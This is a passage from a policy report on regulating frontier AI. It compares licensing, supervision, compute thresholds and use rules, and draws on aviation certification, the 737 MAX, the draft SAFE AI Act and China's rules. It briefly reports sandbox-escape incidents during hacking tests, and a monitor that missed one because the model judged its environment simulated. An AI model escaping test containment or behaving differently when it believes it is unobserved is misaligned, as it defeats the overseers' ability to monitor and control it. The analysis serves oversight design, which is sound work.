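Sharma's licence would exempt Evo 2 because it is open-source work and came largely from academic researchers. Company rules would miss it because it cost too little to train. Training it would take about 1.5 million chip-hours on chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $4 million, or 1/250 of Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger.

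The American government's current reviews would miss it too, because the classified tests under the June 2026 order measure only hacking. An agency could develop biological tests, but it would need a way to choose among the many biological models, and it would have to test an open-weight model after fine-tuning.

Rules on use are more promising when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access, with criteria for legitimate users and methods for verifying them. A university laboratory could then use a risky tool that an anonymous stranger couldn't. Evo 2's weights are public, so nobody can apply such checks to it now. Epoch AI found that developers had released the weights of about 23 per cent of the models it studied, the code for running 58 per cent, and the training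 data for 46 per cent. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Access checks will give less protection as agents get better at this.

### The cases against the controls

In the table, "seen in time" means officials would probably have known of the danger before any harm, and "seen late" means they would have learned of it afterwards. All the entries are the author's analysis.

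| Control | Test incidents | Autumn attacks | Biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for practitioners | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Supervision of companies | Seen late | Resold access: seen late. Open models: not seen | Not seen |
| Approval of models | Not seen | Seen in time, with no power to stop it | Not seen |
| Compute rules | Not seen | Not seen | 2023 threshold: seen in time. Current thresholds: not seen |
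| Rules on use | Not seen | Seen late | Hosted model: seen in time. Open weights: not seen |

The first-column entry for companies could change from "seen late" to "seen in time" if a supervisor required live monitoring of dangerous tests. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. But a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A rule that required only "monitoring" would have let a company use the kind that failed.

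Rules on use could also have worked for the test incidents. California requires a permit to test a driverless car on public roads, and a government could similarly require one to test a model's hacking ability without safeguards. The permit could depend on an inspection of the sandbox and on someone being ready to stop the run. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended. The entry is "not seen" only because no government requires such a permit. The permit would have to bind government testers too, or AISI could have run its test the same way.

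Rating model approval as "seen in time" is debatable for attacks it couldn't have stopped. The warning has some value, because testing a closed model gives officials an idea of what open models will soon be able to do. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. If open models stay four to seven months behind, they will match its hacking ability between October 2026 and January 2027. A government that had tested Mythos in June could have used those months to get hospitals and power companies to fix their known weaknesses.

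The compute entry for the biological model depends on a reporting duty that no longer exists and might not have applied to Evo 2 anyway. The 2023 order required reports from "companies", so the Arc Institute could have argued that a non-profit was exempt. A report would also have been little help in judging the danger, since Evo 2 would have used about the same amount of compute with the viruses left in its training data. Officials would have had to ask what the data contained.

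## Regimes that combine several controls

None of the five controls would have warned officials in time in all three cases, which is a good reason to use several together. Civil aviation has combined controls since the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the US government began licensing pilots and approving aircraft.

### Four approvals for one flight

Before an American airline can carry a passenger, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the pilots, the aircraft design, the individual aircraft and the airline.

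| Approval | What it covers | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot licence | Flying hours, written and practical tests, health, and a separate rating for each type of jet | That the training course describes the aircraft correctly |
| Type certificate | The design, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests | That the factory will build to the design |
| Airworthiness certificate | Whether one particular aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly | That the design is safe |
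| Operator certificate | The airline's maintenance, training, procedures and senior managers | That the manufacturer's manuals are complete |

Certifying a new airliner design typically takes five to nine years. In that time the manufacturer writes the flight manual and maintenance instructions, and an FAA board decides how much training pilots need if they already fly an older version. Airlines base their training courses and maintenance schedules on those documents. They must also report serious faults. If the FAA finds a dangerous fault, it can order every owner of that type to fix it or stop flying.

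Regulators can therefore match the remedy to the fault. They ground one aircraft for a cracked wing and the whole fleet for a bad design, and they can revoke the certificate of an airline that skips maintenance while its competitors keep flying the same model.

AI rules have no close equivalent to the airworthiness certificate. Such a certificate would confirm that the copy of a model running in a given data centre is the version evaluators tested, with the same filters switched on. The secure hardware Ansari assessed might eventually do part of this.

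### The 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

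The FAA had reviewed the MAX as an amendment to a 1967 type certificate, and it left most of the work to Boeing. Under Organization Designation Authorization, selected employees of a manufacturer check designs on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met the rules, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

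Some delegation is unavoidable, since no agency could employ a specialist in every component of an airliner. But Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA first reviewed it. The early version could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, and only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. The final version could move it by 2.5 degrees at a time and also worked at low speed. The inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

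Boeing had some of the missing information. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

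The error then passed through the other approvals. The FAA's training board believed that MCAS worked only at high speed, so it let Boeing leave the system out of the flight manual and required no simulator training. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the board, though a jury acquitted one of them of fraud. Boeing also had money at stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator time. Airlines taught the approved course, and inspectors correctly confirmed that each aircraft matched the approved design.

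Lion Air also made mistakes. The same aircraft had malfunctioned on its previous flight, whose crew landed safely but reported the problem incompletely, and the airline kept the plane in service. After the crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that there could be as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if the software stayed as it was. The agency let the MAX keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

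Regulators that had previously accepted the FAA's judgement were the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. China did so on 11 March 2019, and the United States followed two days later.

Later that year the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2025 it began allowing this again in alternate weeks. The restriction may improve factory quality, but it wouldn't have caught MCAS. Congress passed a more relevant reform in December 2020, requiring the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and prohibiting managers from interfering with them.

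### The staged design for AI

Most plans for frontier AI use training compute to decide which developers to examine, and tests to judge their models. They then rely on supervision of the company to catch what the tests miss, and on rules for particular uses to account for context. The EU's AI Act already has a version of all four controls.

| Stage | What it passes on | What happens if it is wrong |
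|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A list of models and developers to examine | Nobody tests the model |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | A result, the conditions of the test and the safeguards it assumed | The company releases the model with official reassurance |
| Company supervision | Incident reports, changes to the model, and what staff have learned since the test | Users and regulators keep relying on an outdated result |
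| Rules on use | Evidence of failures in hospitals, banks and other workplaces | Each workplace treats a common fault as its own bad luck |

The handover before the last stage is the easiest to neglect. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. A hospital's supplier needs this documentation for the same reason an airline needs a complete flight manual and, like the airline, is unlikely to notice if something is missing.

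A miss by an early control limits what later controls can catch. Suppose that developers train 100 dangerous models over several years. The compute threshold picks out 80, testing stops 90 per cent of those, and company supervision later catches half of the models that testing cleared.

| Design | Models examined | Stopped by tests | Caught by supervision | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 80 | 72 | 4 | 76 |
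| Perfect tests | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Ordinary tests, plus a second way onto the list | 90 | 81 | 4.5 | 85.5 |

Perfect tests would add only four models to the list, because nobody tests the 20 that fall below the threshold. A second way onto the list that found half of those 20 would add ten. It could be a spending trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, or a power to examine any model after a credible tip.

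The example also assumes that supervisors look for their own evidence. If they only reread the test report, they will catch none of the eight models that testing cleared, and the total falls to 72. The FAA's training board was in a similar position when it relied on Boeing's description of MCAS. Supervisors with separate sources, such as whistleblowers, logs of internal use and incident reports, would be more likely to find what the testers missed.

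### The SAFE AI Act

The most ambitious combination of controls before Congress is the draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it above both the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release.

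The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Unlike the independent verification organisations that the other two bills rely on, these evaluators would not risk losing a client. Testing before internal use would also close the gap that Kwon and Casper identified. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties for violations and describes the federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed.

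Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would suit the break-ins during security tests well, because an organisation whose systems a model had entered wouldn't need to show that the developer intended the break-in. It would still have to find out which model was responsible.

The newest part of the draft concerns the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to set and stay within limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research.

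CAISI would probably need to limit both inputs and ability, with checks during training. Inputs such as chips are easy to count, but they are only a rough measure of a model's ability. If a company may only double its training compute each year while algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute still grows sixfold. A limit on ability addresses the danger more directly, but the company may not discover that it has broken the limit until it tests the finished model. CAISI would then have to decide whether the company could keep the model, use it internally or go back to an earlier version.

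Timing is the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft the day it appeared, those measures would still not have applied until June 2028. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, training compute for frontier language models would increase about 11-fold in those 18 months. The delay gives CAISI time to write standards and hire evaluators, but in the meantime the Secretary might not have anyone inside the company to identify which model to halt. Congress could shorten the gap by sending evaluators into companies first and adding the detailed standards later.

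### China's filings, labels and export list

China built its regime in pieces, starting with public-facing services. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. Under rules on generative AI that followed in August 2023, providers of public chatbots with the same potential influence must also pass a security assessment. This is legally a filing, but in practice provincial and then national officials review the service before launch, so it works much like a licence.

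A 2024 technical standard sets out what companies have to test. Unusually, it sets separate limits for refusing too little and refusing too much. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Most of them concern content, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking.

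China links its controls on models, applications and content. By the end of 2024, the national administration had accepted 302 generative AI services, and another 105 applications built on models already on file had gone through a lighter local registration. An application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Online platforms check the metadata and tell users whether an item is confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content. The lighter registration avoids a lot of repeated work, but an error in the original review carries over to every application that cites the filing number.

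The 2023 rules do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do not apply to a developer's internal research agents, however capable those agents are.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must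 register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The American rule of November 2026 targets remote access to chips. China's draft controls the transfer of AI technology but not remote access to models. Each government is restricting what it has most reason to keep from the other. Neither policy affects open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because their weights are already public.

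### What combination costs

The most visible drawback of combined regimes is paperwork. All three federal bills of December 2026, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place. The Act's July version would have overridden many of them. Under the December bills, a large developer could have to report the same incident to New York, California and a federal office, on different deadlines. The definitions of an incident may also differ. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws in some respects and more narrowly in others.

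Legal fees are trivial for a company that spends billions on training. Reporting is a greater burden if the engineers who are trying to contain a model have to write several versions of the same account, but a shared form would solve most of this. Britain's regulators have had a similar problem. In 2020, the four responsible for communications, competition, data protection and finance set up a forum to avoid duplication, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The forum can't overrule its members, so it can't settle a real conflict between their rules.

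Responsibility is harder to assign when a regime combines several controls. After a disaster, the developer can say government evaluators cleared the model, the evaluators can say the company withheld information, and a hospital using the model can say it followed the instructions. Liability helps if the law states plainly that passing a test is not a defence. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop.

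Expert staff are probably the tightest constraint. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and a developer may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. The requirement therefore depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. If developers submitted 40 models a year and CAISI could finish 25, the other 15 could reach the market without a completed evaluation. Adding more stages makes the shortage worse when they all need staff from the same few hundred people who can test a frontier model properly.

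Private evaluators could eventually add capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to do the work first, because there is no independent market yet, and could gradually hand it over to evaluators it has approved. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessment could be faster and more independent. Assigning 20 evaluators to each company would mean hiring about 100 people, which is a lot for a small office but very few compared with aviation or banking supervision.

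People who work inside a company also come to share its point of view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, normally limits each inspector to seven years at one site. Embedded AI evaluators would need shorter postings, because the work changes quickly, and probably a ban on joining the company soon afterwards. A ban would make recruitment harder still, because these companies pay far more than the government does.

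Industry can also influence the rules before anyone enforces them. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A company can have this effect without bad motives, because it knows more about the technology than legislators do and will naturally describe its existing procedures as reasonable.

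### One simple rule instead

The best argument for having fewer controls comes from banking. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared two measures of how well about 100 large banks could absorb losses before the 2008 crisis. The official measure weighted each asset by its riskiness, which required pages of rules and, at a large bank, millions of calculations. The simpler measure, capital divided by total assets, better predicted which banks would fail. The complicated rules had given banks more ways to hide risk and supervisors more material to review.

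The nearest AI equivalent is a flat ban on training above a set amount of compute, as in some proposed international agreements. Inspectors would count chips and operations. They wouldn't need to decide whether a model was deceiving its testers, and no company could win an exemption by writing a persuasive safety case. Everybody would know which single agency was responsible. Governments that don't trust each other may only be able to verify compliance with a rule of this kind.

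When regulators rely on a single measure, people adapt to it. A bank judged only on total assets has a reason to hold the riskiest ones, because a speculative loan counts the same as a government bond. A developer limited only on training compute would put more effort into distillation and inference, which the limit doesn't count. A low enough limit might still prevent the worst outcomes, but it would also stop much harmless work.

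The Basel Committee, which writes international bank capital rules, kept its complicated risk-weighted measure and added a simple one that ignores risk, with a minimum of 3 per cent. Banks have to satisfy both. Holding riskier assets raises the requirement under the weighted measure, and understating the risk of those assets doesn't improve a bank's result on the simple one.
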